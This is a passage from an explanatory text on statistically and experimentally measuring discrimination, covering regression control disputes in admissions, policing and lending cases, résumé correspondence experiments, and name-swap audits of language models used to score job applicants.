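A score of 52 puts the applicant at about the 58th percentile of members, and 62 is the 58th percentile of non-members. Treating both as the same person's scores assumes that people keep their rank when their group changes, and this assumption is the source of the disagreement. Silva criticizes Rosenblatt and Witter's proof for constructing a quantity of this kind from the data and then treating it as a real background cause. In his view, they have shown only that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. No experiment could distinguish a world in which those assumptions hold from one in which they fail.

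Silva's counterexamples show that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent in general. Rosenblatt and Witter are right about a narrower case, which Kusner and colleagues had already described in an appendix. If the predictor uses only background terms that the auditor can calculate exactly from the recorded data, and those terms are independent of the protected attribute, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Many published examples have this form. The three algorithms' poor results matter to anyone considering them, but as Silva points out, an algorithm can fail because its causal model is wrong, and that does not discredit the definition of counterfactual fairness.

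The narrower case also gives critics a way to test some claims of fairness. Suppose a developer calls a score counterfactually fair because it uses only such background terms. The developer's model then predicts equal score distributions across groups. If the distributions differ by more than chance would explain, something in the model is wrong, and a critic can show this without proposing a rival graph. Equal distributions would not prove the developer right, because a model with the wrong value of ρ would also predict them.

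## Statistical analysis of past decisions: disputes over what to control for

Most people who study real decisions take records of past decisions, use regression to control for other characteristics, and treat any remaining difference between groups as a measure of discrimination. Few write out a structural causal model or draw a causal graph, so the list of control variables takes its place. Experts who use the same records with different lists can reach opposite conclusions about discrimination.

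### Omitted and included variables

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors. Omitted-variable bias occurs when an analyst leaves out a legitimate factor that affects decisions and differs between groups. Included-variable bias occurs when an analyst controls for a factor that itself carries discrimination.

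Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants who have always paid their bills on time and 40% of everyone else, regardless of race. Of 100 white applicants, 80 have always paid on time. The lender approves 72 of them and 8 of the other 20, for a total of 80. Of 100 Black applicants, 50 have always paid on time. The lender approves 45 of them and 20 of the other 50, for a total of 65. An analyst whose data lack payment history sees a 15-point gap and may conclude that the lender discriminates. If the analyst runs a regression that controls for payment history, the gap disappears.

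Now suppose an employer promotes only workers with a high school diploma, although having one doesn't affect how well anyone does the job. Of 100 white workers, 60 have a diploma, compared with 20 of 100 Black workers. The employer promotes half of the diploma holders in each group, or 30 white workers and 10 Black workers. If the analyst controls for diplomas, this gap also falls to zero, even though the pointless requirement produced it. Jung and colleagues illustrate the problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a requirement of this kind.

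The regression works the same way in both examples. Payment history is a good control because it helps to predict repayment, and the diploma is a bad one because it predicts nothing the employer needs. An analyst has to establish those facts separately from the regression.

Jung and colleagues analyzed records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. When they controlled for nearly everything that officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. When they instead controlled only for each person's estimated chance of carrying a weapon, the ratio was about 2.

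One reason for the difference is that officers often justified stops with entries such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were a poor guide to who had a weapon. Controlling for these entries treats them as legitimate reasons for a frisk. Stopped white pedestrians were also more likely to be armed, at an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians.

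Officers may have noticed signs of danger they did not record, which would make the risk estimates wrong. Jung and colleagues calculated that the gap would remain even if a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Their method also assumes that finding weapons is the only good reason to frisk someone. If police may reasonably apply different standards in different places, the regression should also control for location. Adding location lowered the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the ratio for Black pedestrians at 2.0.

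This approach works best when a decision has one measurable purpose, such as finding a weapon. A university that wants scholars, athletes, musicians and good roommates has no such purpose, so it is much harder to say which controls are legitimate.

### Harvard admissions

Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014 and accused it of discriminating against Asian-American applicants. Its expert, the Duke University economist Peter Arcidiacono, gave the example of an Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission. According to Courthouse News, he said that chance would be 36% if the applicant were white, 77% if Hispanic and 95% if African-American, and nothing else changed.

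These figures come from a model in which race multiplies the odds of admission. Moving from 25% to 36% multiplies the odds by about 1.7, and the same factor would raise a 5% chance to only about 8%. The example therefore describes an unusually strong applicant. It also changes race while keeping the rest of the file the same, which some critics reject on conceptual grounds.

Harvard openly gave Black and Hispanic applicants some preference based on race. In a later study, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom estimated that these preferences more than quadrupled the admission rate of African Americans and multiplied that of typical Hispanic applicants by 2.4. The main statistical dispute at trial was about the gap between Asian-American and white applicants. In a separate paper, the same researchers estimated that Harvard would admit Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate if it did not penalize them.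 Starting from an admission rate of 5%, that is an increase of about one percentage point.

Harvard's expert, the Berkeley economist David Card, defended a rival model of the same admissions process in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (2018). His estimate of the average effect of being Asian American was less than a tenth of a percentage point and not statistically significant.

| Choice | Arcidiacono's preferred model | Card's preferred model |
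|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni and similar applicants | Left out | Included |
| Parents' occupations | Left out | Included |
| Admission years | Pooled | Analyzed separately |
| Penalty for Asian Americans | Substantial | Not statistically significant |

The personal rating was the most important part of the dispute. Harvard's admissions staff scored each applicant's character, with 1 as the best score, after reading essays, recommendations and interview reports. Counts in *Declaration of Peter Arcidiacono* (2018) imply that Harvard admitted about 26% of applicants with a personal rating of 2 and 2.5% of those with a 3, compared with 12% and 4% for the same scores on the academic rating. The personal rating may be associated with admission partly because readers gave high personal ratings to applicants they already wanted to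 admit.

Asian-American applicants received lower personal ratings than white applicants on average. If the ratings accurately reflected what was in the files, leaving them out of the analysis would create omitted-variable bias and show a penalty that Harvard did not impose. Controlling for the ratings would create included-variable bias and hide part of the penalty if readers marked Asian Americans down because of their race. The experts disagreed about whether the causal graph should have an arrow from race to the personal rating that represents readers' bias.

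Five economists who reviewed both experts' work sided with Arcidiacono, according to The College Fix, a conservative news site. They noted that Asian Americans in the top tenth academically were less likely to receive a high personal rating from the staff than white applicants in the top half. Ratings by alumni who had interviewed the applicants did not have the same disparity. This is evidence of bias among the staff, but not conclusive, because the staff also read letters from teachers and counselors, which might describe Asian-American students less warmly, either accurately or because the writers were biased.

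When Arcidiacono and colleagues controlled for the personal rating, their estimated penalty shrank by less than half, so the rating explains only part of the difference between the experts. The rest must come from their other choices, including which applicants to count. Arcidiacono left out athletes and children of alumni because Harvard gave them special treatment, while Card kept them in because they competed for places in the same class.

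Arcidiacono and colleagues also argue that omitted variables are unlikely to overturn their result, because Asian-American applicants were stronger than white applicants on the recorded qualities associated with admission and the model predicted admissions extremely well. Their argument is most persuasive if applicants who are stronger on recorded qualities also tend to be stronger on unrecorded ones. Card replied that the Asian-American advantage was mainly academic, while white applicants did better on some other dimensions. Harvard also rejected about 88% of applicants with the second-best academic rating, so academic strength was far from enough for admission.

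Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She agreed with Card about including athletes and children of alumni and about analyzing each year separately, but saw merit in running the model both with and without the personal rating. The model showed a small but statistically significant penalty for Asian Americans only when it omitted that rating. She thought that teachers' and counselors' letters might explain some of the gap in ratings, did not rule out some implicit bias, and concluded that Students for Fair Admissions had not proved intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court held Harvard's use of race unlawful in 2023 without choosing between the regressions.

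More data could settle part of this dispute. Harvard could give readers the same files with names and other signs of race removed, and check whether the gap in personal ratings closed. That would test whether the readers were biased, but not whether the teachers were, because their letters would still be in the files. Even if the teachers were biased, people could still disagree about whether Harvard was responsible for relying on their letters.

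### Police use of force

Harvard keeps a file on every applicant it rejects, but police departments usually have no record of the people whom officers notice and leave alone. Better control variables may not make up for these missing records.

Fryer (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, examined about five million stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013, along with three other data sets. In the New York records, Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some force, which could be as mild as an officer putting hands on them. After he controlled for 125 variables, including where the stop took place and how the civilian behaved, the odds of force were still about 18% higher for Black people and 12% higher for Hispanic people. In a national survey that asked civilians about their encounters, the adjusted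 odds were 2.8 times those of white people for Black people and 1.8 times for Hispanic people.

Fryer found no racial difference in police shootings. He estimated that Houston officers were 27% less likely to shoot at Black suspects than at suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. He warned that his results applied only to people who had already interacted with the police. Racial differences in whom officers stopped looked large if he assumed that they stopped people for no particular reason, but he found very little evidence of bias if he assumed that they were trying to prevent violent crime.

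*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that this limitation undermines the comparison. Suppose officers observe 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in identical circumstances. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious and 100 something minor. Officers stop everyone in the serious cases but only minority civilians in the minor ones. They use force in 40% of serious stops and 10% of minor ones.

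| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious conduct | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for minor conduct | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 40 | 50 |
| Force per stop | 40% | 25% |
| Force per person observed | 4% | 5% |

An analyst with only the stop records would find that officers used force against a larger share of the white people they stopped. Yet officers also used force against ten minority civilians whom they would not have stopped if those civilians had been white. Controlling for the seriousness of the conduct does not reveal this, because the rates of force are equal among serious stops and the minor stops include no white civilians for comparison.

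Knox and colleagues derive a correction for the effect of race on minority civilians who were stopped. Let ρ be the share of them whom officers would not have stopped if they had been white. Then

Effect = (force rate for minority stops − force rate for white stops) + ρ × force rate for white stops

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is 25% − 40% + 0.5 × 40% = 5%, or ten of the 200 stopped minority civilians. If there were no bias in stops, ρ would be zero and the ordinary comparison would be correct.

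Police records alone cannot determine ρ, so Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research on New York. One study implied that about 32% of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory. Another found that stops produced evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8% of white suspects and 2.5% of comparable Black suspects. If discriminatory stops never produced evidence, they would have to make up 34% of stops of Black civilians to explain that gap. If they sometimes did, the share would have to be higher.

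Using Fryer's approach, Knox and colleagues attributed about 10% of the recorded uses of force against Black and Hispanic New Yorkers to race, compared with 39% using their own correction. Their estimate of how many people officers laid hands on because of race rose from 75,000 to 307,000. They also found that Fryer's analysis of more severe force had dropped every stop in which officers used only milder force. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force from the data.

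Knox, Lowe and Mummolo have since corrected two errors of their own. In an erratum (2020), they lowered their figure for Hispanic civilians pushed against a wall because of race from at least 26 to at least 22 per 1,000 encounters. In a corrigendum (2026), they reported that they had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some estimates for Black civilians. Neither change affects their main conclusion.

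Their correction assumes that officers report every use of force and never stop a white person in circumstances where they would have let a minority civilian pass. The second assumption could fail if officers suspect white people in a Black neighborhood of buying drugs, although excluding drug-related stops made little difference to the results. Like Fryer's regressions, the correction also assumes that, after adjustment for the recorded circumstances, officers encounter white and minority civilians in comparable situations. The correction covers lesser force in New York, so it does not show that Fryer was wrong about shootings in Houston.

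*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) likewise concludes that analyses that ignore how people enter the records may severely understate the disparity in police violence. It recommends a causal risk ratio, which compares the risk of force for minority and white civilians without limiting the comparison to people who were stopped. In the example above, this ratio is 5% to 4%, or 1.25. Among people stopped, the ratio is 25% to 40%, or 0.625. The ratios differ because officers stopped minority civilians twice as often as white civilians.

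Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that some studies of this kind can be valid even when records are incomplete. In their main example, a police officer arrests someone, and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whether to press charges. Even if the arrest was discriminatory, it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. An analyst can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have treated the same file differently if it had described a person of another race.

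For this to work, the data must satisfy a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

Here M = 1 means that the person was arrested, Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, X is the recorded information about the case, and Y(z) is the decision the prosecutor would make on perceiving race z. Among arrested people with the same recorded information, perceived race must be unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make if they saw the person as Black or as white. Each combination of recorded information must also occur among both Black and white defendants. The analyst needs a record of nearly everything that influenced the prosecutor, but does not need to know why the officer made the arrest.

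Gaebler and colleagues applied this to 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black and 50% of the white arrestees. After adjustment, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The data lacked some evidence that prosecutors saw, such as forensic results. A missing factor as informative as criminal history could not have reversed the sign of the estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offense could have.

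Even an accurate estimate of this kind covers only one stage. In the same county, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly equal rates for drug possession, but 62% of those charged were Black, far more than their share of the population. The researchers note that such charging could still have an unjustified effect on Black residents.

The two groups of researchers partly answer different questions. In the example with 2,000 civilians, suppose officers would also have used force in 10% of minor stops of white people, had they made any. Race would then have no effect on how officers treat people after stopping them. Gaebler and colleagues measure this kind of effect, which is the one needed to audit officers' conduct during stops. But race would still expose ten more minority civilians to force, and an audit of the whole encounter would need to measure that effect, as Knox and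 colleagues do.

The two research groups also disagree about how often the necessary assumption is plausible. Knox and colleagues doubt that stop records can capture an officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which affects both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force. Gaebler and colleagues think case files can come close to capturing what a prosecutor knew. But they concede that the use of force is a hard case when the same officer made the stop, because it is difficult to imagine changing the civilian's perceived race between the two decisions.

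More data could narrow this dispute considerably. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars and matching the license plates to police records. Researchers could then compare the drivers police stopped with those they let pass, and estimate ρ directly. Cameras would not record the officer's state of mind, so the effect of race on conduct after a stop would remain uncertain.

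### Mortgage lending

*The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, a 2021 investigation by the news organization The Markup, analyzed more than two million US mortgage applications from 2019. It reported that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar recorded characteristics, and 40% more likely to reject Latino applicants. The regression controlled for factors including income, debt and loan size, but not for credit scores, which the government removes from the public data. Industry groups objected that lenders rely heavily on those scores.

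In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used confidential data that included applicants' credit scores. Minority applicants had lower scores on average and wanted to borrow more relative to the value of the home. These and other recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in denial rates, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. The economists also had the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which assess applications without using race. They inferred from these recommendations that risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of the remaining gap.

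The Markup's figure is relative and the economists' is absolute, so the contrast is smaller than it appears. If lenders rejected 5% of white applicants, an 80% higher rate would be 9%, a gap of 4 percentage points. The studies also cover different sets of loans, so credit scores may not account for the whole difference between their results. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that leaving out credit information exaggerates how differently lenders treat applicants with the same finances.

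An analysis that controls for credit scores and automated underwriting recommendations does not establish that mortgage lending is free of discrimination. A credit score is a mediator if past discrimination left a family with less money, which led to more missed payments. Controlling for it is appropriate when testing whether loan officers treat equal applicants equally, but not when measuring the total effect of race on who gets a mortgage. Controlling for an automated recommendation can similarly hide harm if the underwriting system gives weight to something that is more common among minority applicants but does not predict default.

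Jung and colleagues give the historical example of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighborhoods. An analyst who controlled for neighborhood would have found no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighborhood to discriminate. But leaving out location can also be a mistake, since location may contain legitimate information about a loan.

The application records, like the police records, are incomplete. If a loan officer discourages Black customers from applying, those customers never appear as denials. If the Black customers who still apply are unusually well qualified, equal denial rates could hide unequal treatment, as equal admission rates could at Berkeley.

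The economist Gary Becker proposed another test for discrimination in lending, which compares how often borrowers from each group repay. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders may have been holding them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show that this test can mislead because it compares average borrowers, while discrimination concerns those close to the cutoff. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender who approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to both groups, but its Black borrowers will repay more often.

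The Markup and its critics disagreed about whether applicants with the same recorded finances were equally creditworthy, and fuller data largely settled that dispute. Records of loan officers' first conversations with customers could show whether they discouraged customers from applying, and repayment records could show whether each factor in a score predicts default. But repayment records exist only for approved loans, so an auditor would still have to make an assumption about how rejected applicants would have repaid. Even with all of this information, the auditor would have to decide whether a lender may rely on an accurate score that is low partly because of past discrimination.

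## Experiments: what changing a name or label reveals

Analysts of past decisions can never be sure their data include everything the decision-maker saw. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the applications themselves. In a correspondence experiment, they send employers fictitious applications that differ systematically only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and count the replies.

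The method developed from in-person audits, in which matched testers of different races applied for the same job or apartment. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces these audits to civic organizations that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination. Using fictitious applicants who exist only on paper avoids two problems with in-person audits. Two people never match exactly, and testers who know the purpose of a study may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result.

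### Two résumé experiments

The best-known correspondence experiment took place in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, describe four steps:

1. **Write the résumés.** They took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city. They sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality before giving any of them a name.
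2. **Choose the names.** Massachusetts birth records showed which first names were far more common in one racial group than in the other. The researchers then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which is distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognize as such.
3. **Assign the names at random.** They usually answered each job advertisement with two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. One of each kind, chosen at random, received a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh.
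4. **Count the callbacks.** They recorded every voicemail or email that invited an applicant to an interview.

They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Applicants with white-sounding names were therefore 50% more likely to get a callback, which means that those with Black-sounding names were a third less likely. (Vecchione and colleagues mistakenly report that Black applicants were 50% less likely to get a callback.) An applicant with a Black-sounding name would have needed about eight more years of experience to close the gap.

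Most advertisements produced no callbacks for anyone. Employers favored the white-sounding names in 8.4% of cases and the Black-sounding names in 3.5%.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the same method to study individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large firms, choosing up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Each job was to receive four pairs of applications, with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names.

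This relative gap of about 9% is much smaller than the 50% in the earlier experiment. The absolute gaps are closer, about 2 percentage points compared with 3.2, because the large firms contacted far more applicants.

The gap also varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical threshold at which they would expect about one false alarm among the 23. Men and women had nearly equal contact rates on average, but some firms favored men and others favored women, so an audit of only the overall average would have missed both.

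### What random assignment establishes

In a causal graph of either experiment, no arrow leads into the applicant's name, because a random draw determined it, so the name and the employer's decision have no common cause. In records of real applicants, names may be correlated with schooling, neighborhood and work history, including details that no researcher has recorded. Random assignment removes all of these correlations, so apart from chance, a difference in callbacks must come from the name or from something the employer inferred from it.

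The result is still an average, so it doesn't show which applicants would have received a call under another name. Kline and colleagues could only calculate the minimum share of jobs where employers discriminated against Black-sounding names, which was 7% across the whole experiment and 20% at the 23 firms.

Random assignment also does not reveal why an employer treats applicants differently. A recruiter might dislike Black applicants, or might assume that they are less productive on average. Kline and colleagues count both as discrimination because they aim to measure unequal treatment "however motivated". An auditor who wants to change a firm's behavior would still want to know the motive, since better information about applicants might correct a false assumption but would do little about dislike.

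Callbacks are also only one stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review by Quillian and others of more than 100 hiring experiments, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Such experiments also miss jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

### Names as signals of social class

Employers may infer more than race from a name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's birth records, 92% of white girls with the experiment's white-sounding names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of Black girls with its Black-sounding names. Among all girls born in the state, the figures were 84% for white girls and 70% for Black girls. The chosen names therefore exaggerated the difference in family background, and employers might have been reacting to class.

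Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by comparing names within each group. If employers were avoiding applicants from poorer families, names more common among children of less educated mothers should have drawn fewer callbacks. The data tended to show the opposite. Only 31% of Latonyas had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 77% of Aishas, but résumés with the name Latonya drew callbacks 9.1% of the time and those with the name Aisha 2.2%. This is weak evidence, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. Mothers' actual education may also differ from what employers imagine.

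Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, with roughly 1,100 applications per name. They detected no differences between names within a group. This makes it unlikely that class signals specific to particular names explain much of the gap in their experiment, although employers might still associate all Black-sounding names with a lower social class.

Other researchers have measured what people infer from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) drew on five studies, the largest with 5,631 participants, and concluded that people infer social class as well as race or ethnicity from racially distinctive names (*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*). In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to recognize a name as Black if, like Nia, it is more common among the children of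 highly educated Black mothers than if, like Tanisha, it is more common among the children of less educated Black mothers.

Choosing different names may not separate race from class, because names can differ both in the class they suggest and in how clearly they signal race. Suppose employers call back 10% of Emilys, 6% of Tanishas and 8% of Nias. Perhaps employers recognize both Tanisha and Nia as Black, and half of Tanisha's disadvantage relative to Emily comes from class. Or perhaps class does not matter, but only half of employers realize that Nia is Black. Both explanations fit the callback rates, so the experimenter needs separate evidence of how people perceive the names.

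Experimenters can use databases of name ratings to find Black-sounding and white-sounding names that suggest similar levels of education. *Validated Names Selection* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 44,000 ratings of 600 names by 4,026 people, who judged the likely race, income, education and citizenship of a person with each name. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics.

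Whether to match names on perceived class depends on the causal graph. If the name itself suggests class, as "Tanisha" might compared with "Nia", then matching removes a second, unwanted signal. But an employer might infer that an applicant is Black and assume for that reason that she is poor. Perceived class is then a mediator between perceived race and the decision, and matching on it would hide part of the discrimination the experiment is meant to measure.

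### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that a correspondence experiment can produce a gap between two groups even if employers regard them as equally good on average and penalize neither. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains how this happens when unobserved qualities vary more in one group than in the other.

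Suppose employers call applicants whom they expect to score at least 60 points. A résumé provides some of the points, and the employer guesses the rest from qualities the résumé does not show. These guesses average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 10 points for white applicants and 5 for Black applicants. If the résumé is worth 50 points, an applicant needs a guess of at least +10. That is one standard deviation above average for a white applicant and two for a Black applicant, so employers call 16% of the white applicants and 2% of the Black ones. With a 70-point résumé, an applicant needs a guess of only −10 or higher, and employers call a larger share of the Black applicants.

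| Value of résumé | Penalty for Black applicants | White callback rate | Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | None | 16% | 2% |
| 70 points | None | 84% | 98% |
| 70 points | 5 points | 84% | 84% |

In the last row, employers deduct five points from every Black applicant, but the difference in variance completely hides the deduction. From the callback rates alone, the experimenter cannot tell which row applies. The experimenter also usually cannot know whether the fictitious résumés are stronger or weaker than those employers normally receive.

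Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality. If unobserved qualities vary less in one group, a better résumé makes more difference to that group's chances. In his model, where the unobserved part follows a normal distribution, the callback rates are

P(callback | white) = Φ((βX − c) / σ_W)

P(callback | Black) = Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ_B)

Here X is the quality of the résumé, β is its effect on the employer's assessment, c is the bar, γ is the adjustment for being Black, and σ_W and σ_B are the standard deviations of the unobserved part. Φ converts a distance from the bar, in standard deviations, into a callback rate.

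In the example with the five-point penalty, improving the résumé from 50 to 70 points moves white applicants from one standard deviation below the bar to one above it, and Black applicants from three below to one above. The same 20 points therefore equals two standard deviations for white applicants and four for Black applicants, so one standard deviation is 10 points for white applicants and 5 for Black applicants. With the better résumé, both groups are one of their own standard deviations above the bar, so white applicants clear it by 10 points and Black applicants by 5, and the five-point difference is the hidden penalty.

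This works only if a better résumé raises the employer's assessment equally for both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, to which Neumark applied the method, higher quality raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Under Neumark's assumption, this difference is a sign that unobserved qualities vary more among Black applicants. But Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that some employers stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name, in which case a better résumé would not raise their assessment.

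The data can partly test whether variance is the explanation. If it is, experience, honors, computer skills and all other credentials should lose the same proportion of their effect for Black applicants. Neumark could not reject this pattern, but employers who discount all of a Black applicant's credentials equally would also produce it. In one simulation where the equal-effects assumption was false, the method misestimated the size of the discrimination but not its direction.

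With the correction, Neumark's main estimates of the racial gap grew from 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9. The corrected estimates were imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and the difference in variance could have been due to chance. The result is better evidence that the objection does not account for the original gap than that the true gap is larger.

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten experiments they could find with suitable data. The four housing experiments still showed discrimination. In the six labor market experiments, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

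| Experiment | Original gap | Corrected gap | Standard error of corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 points | +4.4 points | 6.8 |
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 points | −10.2 points | 2.4 |
| Chinese names, Canada | −5.3 points | −13.1 points | 4.6 |
| Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 points | −7.6 points | 7.8 |
| Malay names, Malaysia | −15.2 points | +24.4 points | 10.8 |

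After the correction, the estimate for Pakistani names hardly moved and lost significance only because it became less precise. The estimate for Malay names reversed, and the new estimate depends heavily on the model's assumption, inferred from the data, that unobserved qualities varied about nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay applicants.

Researchers also disagree about whether a gap caused by variance is a false result. Neumark argues that it is an artifact of sending résumés within a narrow range of quality, and would not hold for the mix of applicants that employers really see. Yet in the example with the 50-point résumé, the name did reduce an applicant's chance of a callback from 16% to 2%. An auditor can therefore validly conclude that employers treated these résumés differently because of the name. Neumark's objection matters if the auditor also claims that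 employers undervalue Black applicants, or that the gap would be similar for stronger or weaker résumés.

### Testing a language model

An auditor can run a similar experiment on a language model, an AI system that generates text in response to a prompt. The auditor asks the model to score a résumé or recommend whether to interview the applicant, then repeats the request with a different name or stated group.

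Testing a model has an advantage over writing to employers, because the model can assess the same résumé under both names in separate sessions. Its answers may vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should run each version many times. If the model recommends an interview in 70 of 100 runs under one name and 55 of 100 under the other, the auditor has evidence about that particular résumé as well as about the average across résumés.

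Two audits of the same model can report very different gaps. Suppose a model's scores average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and changing the name lowers every score by 2 points. The resulting gap in interview rates depends on the minimum score the employer requires.

| Score needed for an interview | Original name | Changed name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 1.3 points |
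| 70 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 points |
| 85 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.2 points |

Changing the name would have almost no effect in an audit where the model judges whether applicants are minimally qualified, but it would reduce applicants' interviews by a third in an audit where the model selects only a few top applicants. Auditors should therefore compare the underlying scores, where a model provides them, before concluding that two results conflict. They should also test résumés of different strength, for the same reason that Neumark recommends it in experiments on employers.

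The choice of signal can affect the result as much as the prompt does. Names may suggest class as well as race to a model, as they do to people. Stating the applicant's race avoids that ambiguity, but real applications rarely do so. If names produce a gap and stated race does not, the model might be responding to class, or it might be treating an explicit mention of race as a special case. To investigate, an auditor could compare several names that people associate equally strongly with one race but with different levels of education.

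Realistic test settings matter too. Vecchione and colleagues describe a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when it recommended 99% for public safety work. The testers replied that 80% was the default, so real users were likely to rely on it. A comparable test of a hiring model would use the employer's own prompt, job description and cutoff. It would also examine what recruiters do with the recommendations, because a manager may overrule the model more often for one group even if the model treats both names equally.

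### Attribute swaps and counterfactuals

Changing a name or label while keeping everything else the same is an attribute swap. Counterfactual fairness uses a different comparison, in which the mediators M change along with the attribute. With m for the mediators' recorded values, the two comparisons are

Attribute swap: Ŷ(a, m) compared with Ŷ(a′, m)

Counterfactual: Ŷ(a, M(a)) compared with Ŷ(a′, M(a′))

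They can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier example of an employer's test, if membership of the religion lowers every score by exactly 10 points, the member who scored 52 would have scored 62 as a non-member.

| Employer's rule | Change only the label (score stays 52) | Change religion in the causal model (score becomes 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 55 for everyone | Fails either way | Fails as a member, passes as a non-member |
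| Pass mark of 45 for members, 55 for others | Passes as a member, fails as a non-member | Passes either way |

The swap shows no effect of religion under the first rule and a clear effect under the second, while the counterfactual shows the reverse. Both results are correct because the swap measures only how the employer responds to the label, while the counterfactual also includes how religion affected the applicant's score before the employer saw it.

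Résumé experiments are attribute swaps, which some critics think makes them a poor model of racial discrimination. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) points out that Black applicants in the United States face barriers to building an impressive résumé. Two applicants with identical résumés may therefore have overcome very different obstacles, and treating them identically may be unfair. A swap cannot detect this problem because it keeps the résumé fixed.

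Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, state what an experimenter must assume to interpret a name swap as a change of race. For two résumés that differ only in the name, and the races most common among people with each résumé,

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

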